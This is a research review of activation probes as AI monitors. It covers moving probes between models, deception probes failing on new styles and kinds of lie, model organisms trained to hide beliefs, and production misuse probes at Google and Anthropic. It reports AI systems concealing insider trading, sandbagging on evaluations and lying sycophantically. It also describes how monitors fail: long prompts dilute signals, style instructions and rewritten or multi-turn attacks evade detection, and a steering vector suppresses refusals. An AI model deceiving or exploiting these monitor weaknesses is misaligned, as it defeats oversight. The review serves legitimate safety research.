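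The probe results come from much smaller models. On eight yes/no classification datasets, a probe moved from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. The team also moved probes that read only a few sparse autoencoder features, but these did badly on code and language identification until retrained. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) extends the range a little, using 2,000 unlabelled pairs of activations to move a sentiment probe from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one. The moved probe had an AUROC of 0.875, against 0.885 for a probe trained on the larger model.

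Chen and colleagues took steering vectors that make a model reply in a particular language and moved them from Gemma's 2B model to its 9B model. Across 20 languages, the moved vectors produced the right language in 22% of replies on average, compared with 32% for native vectors, which were built on the 9B model. Results varied widely by language. The moved German vector worked in 83% of replies (native: 85%), but the Greek one worked in only 4% (native: 87%). The moved French vector worked in 69% of replies and the native one in 9%, a gap that mostly reflects how poor the native vector was. Vectors for languages that are common in web text moved better, plausibly because the team fitted the maps between the models on overwhelmingly English web text, which provided little information about how the larger model represents Greek.

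A similar split appears among sparse autoencoder features. Features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly kept their role after transfer. Features that track meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, with fewer in between. Safety properties such as deception are matters of meaning, so successful transfer of one is weak evidence that another will transfer. Steering towards formatting instructions also transferred poorly between the chat versions of Gemma. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because chat prompts contain special markers that were absent from the text they used to fit the map. Fitting the map on chats would probably work better for monitoring a chat model.

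The best-known number from this work, a saving of about 50%, is for training sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder moved from Gemma-2-2B to 9B leaves 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained, twice as much as on the 2B model. That is too much to use it directly, but it is a good starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair, starting from the moved version cut the compute needed to explain about 90% of the variation by 30% to 50%. Fitting the map took only about 1% of the compute of a full autoencoder run. These estimates leave out the compute used to run the language models and collect activations, which would be much larger for a frontier model.

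In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map links their activations at suitable layers. They picture each model's activations as a different projection of one larger set of shared features. To test this, they fitted a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens and used it to transfer a vector that suppresses refusals. The transferred vector worked about as well as one built on the 9B model, though each point on their curves averages only 15 replies. They also report that Oozeer and colleagues, in concurrent work, transferred interventions mainly with a nonlinear network and got mixed or negative results from affine maps.

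Two later studies cover far larger gaps in size. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) avoids the matrix by describing each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples, called anchors. If both models use the same 500 anchors, both descriptions have 500 entries, and the same probe can be applied to both. On multiple-choice exam questions, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the large model. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can still work after being moved to a much larger model. The high score is strange, because a probe trained and tested on the 1B model reached only 0.682. The large model's clearer activations must account for much of the gain, and the method should also be tested on properties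 like deception. Moving a probe from the 70B model to the 1B model gave results close to chance.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used maps between models to move a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The direction discourages a reasoning model from rechecking its work. After Vitenko tuned its strength for each model, it cut generated tokens on 400 maths questions by 30% to 35% at every size. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the maps alone don't explain the effect. Vitenko also tested a simpler direction, a difference of averages, on the 8B model. The version built on that model cut tokens by 26.7% and the version moved from the small model cut them by 22.0%, so the move lost about a fifth of the effect.

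### Moving between families

A probe built by an outsider has usually been trained on a model from a different family than the one it is meant for. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between each pair of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, in both directions, using maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained directly on the target model. Moved steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

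The native probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. If a native probe scores 0.97, a moved probe that keeps 81% to 91% of the margin above chance would score between 0.88 and 0.93, so its error (1 minus AUROC) would be two to four times as large. Sadeghi and Becker also report the distance between the two groups of scores in standard deviations, and the moved probes kept 65% to 79% of it. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the native probe catches about 63% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the moved one catches between 28% and 41%. Part of the loss probably comes from the choice of text, since the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment.

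Results were weaker for a harder property: whether a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested probes for this property on seven models with between 1B and 8B parameters. Their maps blend several layers of one model to approximate each layer of another. When they used these maps to apply a smaller model's probe to a larger model's activations, the average AUROC was 0.658, compared with 0.605 for linear regression between single layers. They fitted each map on only about 1,000 conversations. The main comparison also doesn't include probes trained on the larger models, so the low scores may reflect a hard task rather than poor transfer.

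Some attempts to pass whole activations between models have failed. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and found that one model could finish the other's answers only when the map connected the very top of the two residual streams. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) replaced one Pythia model's activations with translated ones, and the model's rate of correct answers fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. These failures are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's results from the middle layers, because a probe needs the map to preserve only a single direction, whereas finishing an answer requires almost everything in the activation.

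### Do large models converge on the same representations?

The usual explanation for why probes can be moved between models is that good models end up with similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence is that as vision models and language models grow, their representations become more similar in which items are close together and which are far apart. If networks are converging in this way, moving probes should get easier as models improve.

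Gröger and colleagues dispute how to measure this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Wider activations can get higher similarity scores even when they are unrelated, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they corrected for both effects by comparing the scores with those for shuffled data. The growth in similarity with model size then largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, but remained for measures based only on whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to a maximum over layers, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

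*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of models from 1.5B to 72B parameters, raises a further objection. Models with random, untrained weights were more similar to one another than trained models were, so shared architecture must account for some of the similarity. The trained models were similar mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. A probe for the content of a text may therefore transfer more easily than a probe for what the model is about to do.

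This dispute has limited relevance to moving probes, because a probe needs only one direction to line up. An affine map can also stretch and shear the space, so it can work even when distances differ between the two models. Strong overall similarity wouldn't guarantee that a particular direction is preserved, as the Greek steering vector shows, so the only reliable check is to move the probe and test it.

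### When moving beats retraining

Moving a probe saves labelling, but it still requires activations from the large model, both to fit the map and to run the probe afterwards. Sudakov and colleagues note that their method therefore works only on open models, or on closed ones if the provider runs it. Anyone with enough access to fit the map could also train a new probe on the large model.

Moving a probe often doesn't even save many labels. A label such as "this statement is false" applies to the text, so the researcher can run the same labelled texts through the large model and retrain the probe without labelling anything new. Large models also tend to need fewer labels. On the 72B model, probes for four of the six datasets that Wu and Wei built reached an error of 0.10 with fewer labelled texts than Sadeghi and Becker used to fit a single map. When the labelled texts are available, retraining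 is simpler than moving the probe and will usually give a better one.

Moving a probe makes more sense when the labelled texts are not available. A laboratory might hold private or dangerous examples that it can't pass on, but it could share a few thousand probe weights. Moving also suits a team with many probes, because one map serves all the probes that read the same layer. A team can also try dozens of datasets and probe designs on a 1B model, which takes little compute, before moving the best probe.

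The hardest case is a label that depends on what the model does, such as whether it lied. The old labels don't apply to the large model, and collecting new ones means finding examples of the large model behaving that way. Moving the probe would save the most work in this case, but the small model's probe is also most likely to be wrong about the large model. Sadeghi and Becker have some encouraging evidence from a probe for questions that a model can't answer. The three models agreed only moderately about which questions those were, yet moved probes kept 89% to 96% of their AUROC above chance. However, most of the positive examples were questions that the model declined to answer, which is much easier to detect than a lie.

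A team with a few labels from the large model would want to know how many it needs before retraining works better than transferring a probe. The main comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Sadeghi and Becker don't show this, because they use native probes trained on full datasets.

### The remaining gap in size

| What moved | From and to | Increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, Pythia (Chen and colleagues) | 70M to 160M | 2.3 times |
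| Steering vectors, Gemma-2 (Chen and colleagues; Bello and colleagues) | 2B to 9B | 4.5 times |
| Sentiment probe, Pythia (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*) | 70M to 410M | 5.9 times |
| Probe on exam questions, Llama (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*) | 1B to 70B | 70 times |
| Steering direction, Qwen3 (Vitenko) | 1.7B to 235B | 138 times |

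The developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, so any size comparison with a frontier model relies on an assumption. If such a model has a trillion parameters, it is 14 times as large as the largest model in the table that a probe has been moved to, and a thousand times as large as a 1B model. Vitenko's 235B model is closer in size, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 22 billion parameters per token, and the result is for a steering direction rather than a probe.

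Bello and colleagues ask how large the difference in size can be before linear maps stop working, and give 100 million to 70 billion parameters as an example of a jump that has not yet been shown to work. The Llama result suggests that a 70-fold jump can work for at least one property. Research on circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task inside a model, gives reason for caution. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) found that circuits were harder to move as the gap in size grew, and often easier to move from a large model to a small one than the reverse.

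A frontier developer is in a better position than these comparisons suggest. It can read its own model's activations, and it may have smaller models with the same tokenizer and similar training data, the conditions under which Bello and colleagues expect affine maps to work. It could also transfer the probe through several progressively larger models and check it at each size. An outside group with a probe from an open model has a harder task because the target model differs in both size and family, and the group still needs the developer to fit the map.

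## Probes on inputs unlike their training data

A probe can do well on test examples from its own dataset and still fail on other texts, even when the model stays the same. Training adjusts the probe's weights to separate positive examples from negative ones, and any difference between the two groups will help. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to detect the instruction. If the lies differ from the honest answers in tone or topic, it may learn to detect that difference instead. Test examples from the same dataset contain the same differences, so they can't reveal the problem.

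Suppose activations have two entries. The first is 1 when the model's statement is false and 0 when it is true. The second is 2 when the prompt told the model to lie and 0 when it didn't. The training data contains only honest answers without the instruction, (0, 0), and lies with it, (1, 2). Subtracting the honest average from the lying average gives a probe with $w = (1, 2)$. The honest answers score 0 and the lies score 5, so a sensible threshold is halfway between them, at 2.5.

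| Example | Activation | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, no instruction to lie | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Lie, with the instruction | (1, 2) | 5 | Yes |
| Lie, without the instruction | (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| True answer despite the instruction | (0, 2) | 4 | Yes |

The probe's AUROC is 1 on the first two rows and 0 on the last two. Yet the model represents falsehood in the first entry. The same method applied to all four kinds of example would give $w = (1, 0)$, which separates lies from true answers perfectly.

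### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe, using Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, each training example is a short factual statement inserted into the conversation as if the model had written it. The statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe reads the activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement, so its input covers only a fragment such as "The blue whale is the...", which is not yet true or false.

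The label records only which instruction came first, so strictly speaking the probe is trained to detect an instruction. Researchers hope that a model told to deceive is in a similar internal state to one that deceives for other reasons. In one test scenario, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets like these, although it was trained only on one-line facts, which gives the hypothesis some support.

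Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

From the start, the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and later researchers found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), the original team emphasised that current probes were not yet robust.

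Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689, and scores ranged from 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure to 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations nearly always contained enough information to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. In one of the failures, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson protecting the company's reputation. Asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model told the truth, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been responding to the conflict in the scenario or to the model's departure from its assigned role.

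Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in accuracy, and the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figure for instructions was almost the same, at 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. But the same pattern would appear if each probe had partly learned something specific to its own instructions.

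Choosing the best-matched instructions for each dataset with hindsight raised the average AUROC to 0.797. A single pair of instructions, chosen using a small validation set, reached 0.721. Matching is therefore most useful to a developer who already knows what sort of lie to expect.

### Style and layer in the Gemma 3 stress test

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar tested how changing the style of the answers affects such probes. The models were the assistant versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Probes on the last token of the answer separated the two conditions almost perfectly at every size.

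Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", and applied the old probes to the new answers. The eight styles included Shakespearean, childlike, robotic and sarcastic.

| Model | AUROC on plain answers | Depth of the probed layer | Average AUROC over eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 31% | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 97% | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 48% | 0.609 |
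| 27B | 1.000 | 44% | 0.485 |

On the 27B model, the probe did no better than guessing. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned. If this were a general effect of size, probes could also fail on frontier models. That would run counter to the size laws, which Wu and Wei measured on inputs similar to the probes' training data.

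Training the probes on more varied text fixed the problem. Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the probes' training data for the 4B and 27B models, then tested the new probes on the other four styles. They averaged 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data alone caused the decline with size.

That conclusion overstates the effect of the training data. The probed layer in the 27B model also changed between the two experiments, from 27 to 34. The probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.921 on the four held-out styles at layer 34, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Of the total gain of 0.50, about 0.44 came with the change of layer and only 0.06 from the varied training data. The average for the 4B probe trained only on plain answers also rose between the experiments, from 0.78 to 0.92, and the paper doesn't explain why.

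The choice of layer also weakens the evidence for a trend with size. Kumar picked each model's layer by its score on plain answers, but every layer past the first third of the network scored above 0.996, so the choice was nearly arbitrary. The chosen layers were at very different depths, and the most robust probe, on the 4B model, was the only one near the end of its network. These four averages therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of depth. They do show that a near-perfect score on plain answers is no guide to whether a layer's probe will still work when the style changes.

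### Lies that failed

Models often failed to lie when told to. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive contained the correct answer. Kumar compared these failed lies with the successful ones on the 4B and 27B models and found that the probes separated both from honest answers equally well, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000. A probe for false statements should have struggled with the failed lies, which belong in the fourth row of the two-entry example, so these probes most likely detected the instruction to lie.

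Two other results fit this. Probes in the first fifth of each network already scored above 0.98. Kumar excluded the early layers when choosing the best layer because they may just encode the prompt. A text classifier scored close to 0.5, so the cue was probably not in the choice of words.

The failed lies don't prove that the probe is useless, because a model that tries to lie and blunders may still intend to deceive, and a developer would want to know. Kumar acknowledges that the probe may be detecting either this intent or the prompt, and thinks the scores favour the prompt. The probe's success with varied styles doesn't show which it detects, because every style included the instruction to lie. These experiments can't show whether the probe would detect deception by a model that had its own reasons to deceive and no such instruction in its prompt.

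### One direction or several

Kumar also argues that deception can't be represented by a single direction. Kumar uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A probe restricted to the first component scored 0.61 to 0.80, while one that read the first five scored 0.91 to 0.99.

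But every linear probe is a single direction, however many components it reads, because it has only one list of weights. The full linear probe scored at least 0.998, so one direction was enough on this dataset, though it wasn't the direction of greatest variation. It need not be, as the four statements about Paris and Cairo at the start show. Their activations vary most along the direction (1, 1), where the true statements score 2 and 6 and so do the false ones. This direction tracks the city and has an AUROC of 0.5 for falsehood, while the direction (1, −1) separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly.

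Boxo and colleagues trained a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14B one. When many directions work on one dataset, training can produce a probe that uses any of them, and some may not work on another dataset.

The best evidence in Kumar's study against a universal deception probe comes from testing probes on kinds of deception they were not trained on. The study used three kinds, which were the instructed lies just described, role-play in which the model plays a character who deceives, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind they were trained on. The table gives their AUROC on the others.

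| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Instructed lies | Contradicted beliefs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Instructed lies | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
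| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Most of these probes would be useless in a monitor. Some score well below 0.5, so they detect something relevant, but its relation to the label has flipped. Nobody would know to reverse their predictions without labels from the new data.

Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The six scores average 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest, so the three smaller models show no such trend. The drop at 27B comes mainly from probes that reversed, which would be unexpected if the kinds were just unrelated. Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer best suited to the new data and found no improvement, which suggests that a poor choice of layer was not the cause. However, the averages reported for the original probes in that comparison (0.711 at 12B and 0.602 at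 27B) don't match the transfer table.

### Why failed transfer leaves the question open

Earlier work on probes for true and false statements was more encouraging. The online post *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B, an older open model, using 18 datasets and eight training methods. When tested on new datasets, 36% of the probes from the middle and later layers reached more than 80% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on those datasets. The best probe reached 92.8% of that accuracy on average.

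This measure is generous, because guessing on a true-or-false question recovers more than half of the best possible accuracy whenever that is below 100%. If the best possible accuracy is 90%, a probe that is right 72% of the time recovers 80% of it. In a comment on the post, a researcher who worked on *The Geometry of Truth*, an earlier paper on truth probes, compared Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and reported that such probes seemed to generalise better on the larger ones.

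*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile the two pictures. The team trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: facts, definitions, logical inferences, events in fiction and ethical judgements. The probes transferred well among these five but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

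They then trained one probe on all the kinds together, and it did about as well on each kind as the best individual probe. So one direction worked for all of them, although training on a single kind had failed to find it. For the same reason, failed transfer between two kinds of deception, as in Kumar's table, can't rule out a shared direction.

The joint probe was trained on every kind of lie on which it was tested, so it may have combined several separate cues and might still fail on a new kind. Ying and colleagues also found that steering the model along the general direction slightly worsened its answers, while steering along the more specific directions improved them. A probe may be able to read the general direction even if that direction plays little part in producing the model's answers.

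Post-training seems to contribute to the problem. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 on the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 on the assistant version.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) also found that a probe can fail to use information available to it. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three of the datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used. It scored 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when it had to report on its trades, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

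The role-play data was enough to train a better probe, provided the probe used only the right principal components. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled target examples to choose 8 to 15 components, but set the weights with role-play data alone, the score rose to 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. They also chose components without any target data, by having a language model describe what each one seemed to track and keeping the 19 it rated most likely to carry over. That probe scored 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

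### Liars' Bench and the wording of a denial

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of lie detectors so far. It has 72,863 honest and dishonest responses in seven datasets, all written by the four open models under test, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters. The benchmark sets each probe's threshold so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that probes trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive did little better than guessing on most of the datasets.

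The hardest dataset contains hazardous questions whose answers the model has been shown to know. Under pressure to avoid harm, the model often denies knowing the answer. On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at the model's middle layer and got an AUROC of 0.936. But all 139 lies scored below the benchmark's threshold, so their probe detected none of them at that threshold.

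Even the 0.936 is less impressive than it seems, because almost any direction that responds to the wording of a denial of knowledge will do well on this dataset. Of the 139 lies, 125 say in some form that the model doesn't know the answer, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A rule that checks whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the dataset with 1,000 random directions, and the 97.5th percentile of their AUROCs was 0.926.

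To control for wording, they compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that consisted of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, compared with 0.733 for the upper end of the random directions. Some signal remained, but the lies and the honest replies answered different questions, so that signal could partly reflect the topic.

They also built a direction meant to track whether the model knew the answer, by giving it the same scripted denial after questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer. It scored 0.793 on the identical replies, about the same as the probe. It also beat the random directions on Mistral's 24B model and, narrowly, on Qwen2.5-72B, but not on Gemma-3-27B, where only 34 lies were available.

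The same study includes the held-out test that was missing for Ying and colleagues' joint probe. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on five others. Probes trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850, or 0.915 without the knowledge denials. More varied training data therefore seems to help probes detect new kinds of lie too, at least on this model.

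Results are less encouraging on a stricter measure. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset and compared six detectors on all four models. The best result was on Llama, where a detector caught 47% of the lies. All four are large open models, and the lies are still fairly artificial.

### Models built to deceive

The most worrying deception for a developer would come from a model that acquired a hidden goal during training and lied to protect it. Researchers have no confirmed natural examples to test, so they train models to lie about something and call them model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

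Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt had requested with lies that a model had learned in training. They tested four detectors: two activation probes, a classifier that uses the tested model's probabilities for its possible answers, and another language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. The rank correlations between capability and detection were 0.41 to 0.71. This is the broadest evidence that detection of prompted lies improves in stronger models, and it extends well beyond the model sizes that Wu and Wei measured.

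The trained liars were much harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues made 13 of them from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly. The three detectors that don't read the written reasoning had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies from the original models. On the trained liars, they scored 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector that does read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. All the trained liars were about the same size, so the experiment can't show whether trained lying also becomes easier to detect in larger models. The team also didn't train any of them against the detectors, which can make a probe less effective.

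A low score on a model organism doesn't always mean that the detector failed. If the model isn't lying, a good lie detector shouldn't flag it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that many of these models are lying in the relevant sense. They discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, which may have no aim of misleading her and may just have learned a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. They raise similar doubts about role-play, where the model may be following instructions within a fiction, and about prompts that change what the model believes.

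Cooney and colleagues looked at seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Their own models passed a more demanding check. One had learned to believe that the user was female and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it chose the feminine forms and cited the user's sex in its written reasoning. When asked directly, it reasoned that it did know the user's sex, then denied knowing it.

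Other tests on purpose-built models may be too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, made by finetuning models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on a narrow topic. The team ran unrelated web text through each model before and after finetuning and averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens. This change alone often revealed the topic. Adding it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made the model respond to a request for a joke with text about cakes.

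An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A frontier model is trained much more broadly, and a goal that emerged from that training might not leave such obvious traces. An interpretability tool that finds a narrowly trained model's secret may therefore be relying on a trace that wouldn't exist in a real case.

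Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the narrow training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. Mixing would make model organisms more realistic, though the team can't rule out other artefacts. It also wouldn't address Smith and colleagues' objection that researchers still lack examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence.

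## Probes on deployed frontier models

The most direct evidence that probes work on the largest models comes from the companies that own them. Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both use probes to watch for misuse of their commercial systems, and both published detailed accounts in January 2026. Each company trained new probes on its own models' activations, so only the method carried over. Neither company discloses the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't check the results against the curves that Wu and Wei fitted to smaller models.

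### Short training prompts and million-token inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's commercial models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because people defending computer systems ask very similar questions. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short. Real prompts can be far longer, for example when a programmer pastes in a whole codebase, so the team also tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

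A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. As an invented example, suppose 20 harmful tokens each score 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, the same as for a harmless prompt.

Attention pooling is a partial remedy. The probe learns two lists of weights, $q$ for how much each token should count and $v$ for how harmful it looks:

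$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$, which Google's version first passes through a small neural network. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. The research group EleutherAI tried attention probes on two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters. Eight-head probes mostly beat simple averaging, but on one group of datasets they were not clearly better than reading the last token.

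Attention pooling still fails if the prompt is long enough. If each harmful token in the example counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, the 20 harmful tokens carry 97% of the weight in the short prompt but only 0.3% in the long one. Google's attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

The team's MultiMax design avoids dilution by taking each head's highest-scoring token, however long the prompt is. But any of the million tokens in a long harmless prompt could be an odd one that scores high. For further experiments, the team selected a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. With equal weights, a lone token scoring 6 among nine scoring −1 gives an average of −0.3 and raises no alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row still average 5.

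The table also includes a linear probe with a running average, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2025 in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. After each token, the probe averages the new score with the previous running average, and its final score is the highest running average reached. The last two rows show results for language models that Google prompted to classify the requests.

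| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
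| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets, including several that are not in the table. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore raises the weighted error as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

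Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the problem, much as varied training data helped the deception probes on open models. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The choice of probe design matters mainly when inputs differ from the training data. On public datasets with similar training and test examples, the ordinary attention probe on Gemma-2-9B did as well as any of the new designs.

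The team also designed probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at its own version of taking the maximum. Its final design had an error of 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's error to call either better.

### Probes against language-model monitors

Kramár and colleagues' results support their claim that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language models, but not their claim that the probes perform better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than any probe, and only the smaller Flash Lite did worse than the selected probe (3.71%). The uncertainty is wide enough that this order could change, so "comparable", which the paper also uses, is a fairer description.

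The probe and Flash also tend to miss different kinds of attack. The selected probe missed 2% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 9% for Flash. It did much worse than Flash on attacks that developed over several turns of conversation (26% against 14%) and on attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them (42% against 21%). The probe's training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may explain part of the gap on those attacks. The team acknowledges that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

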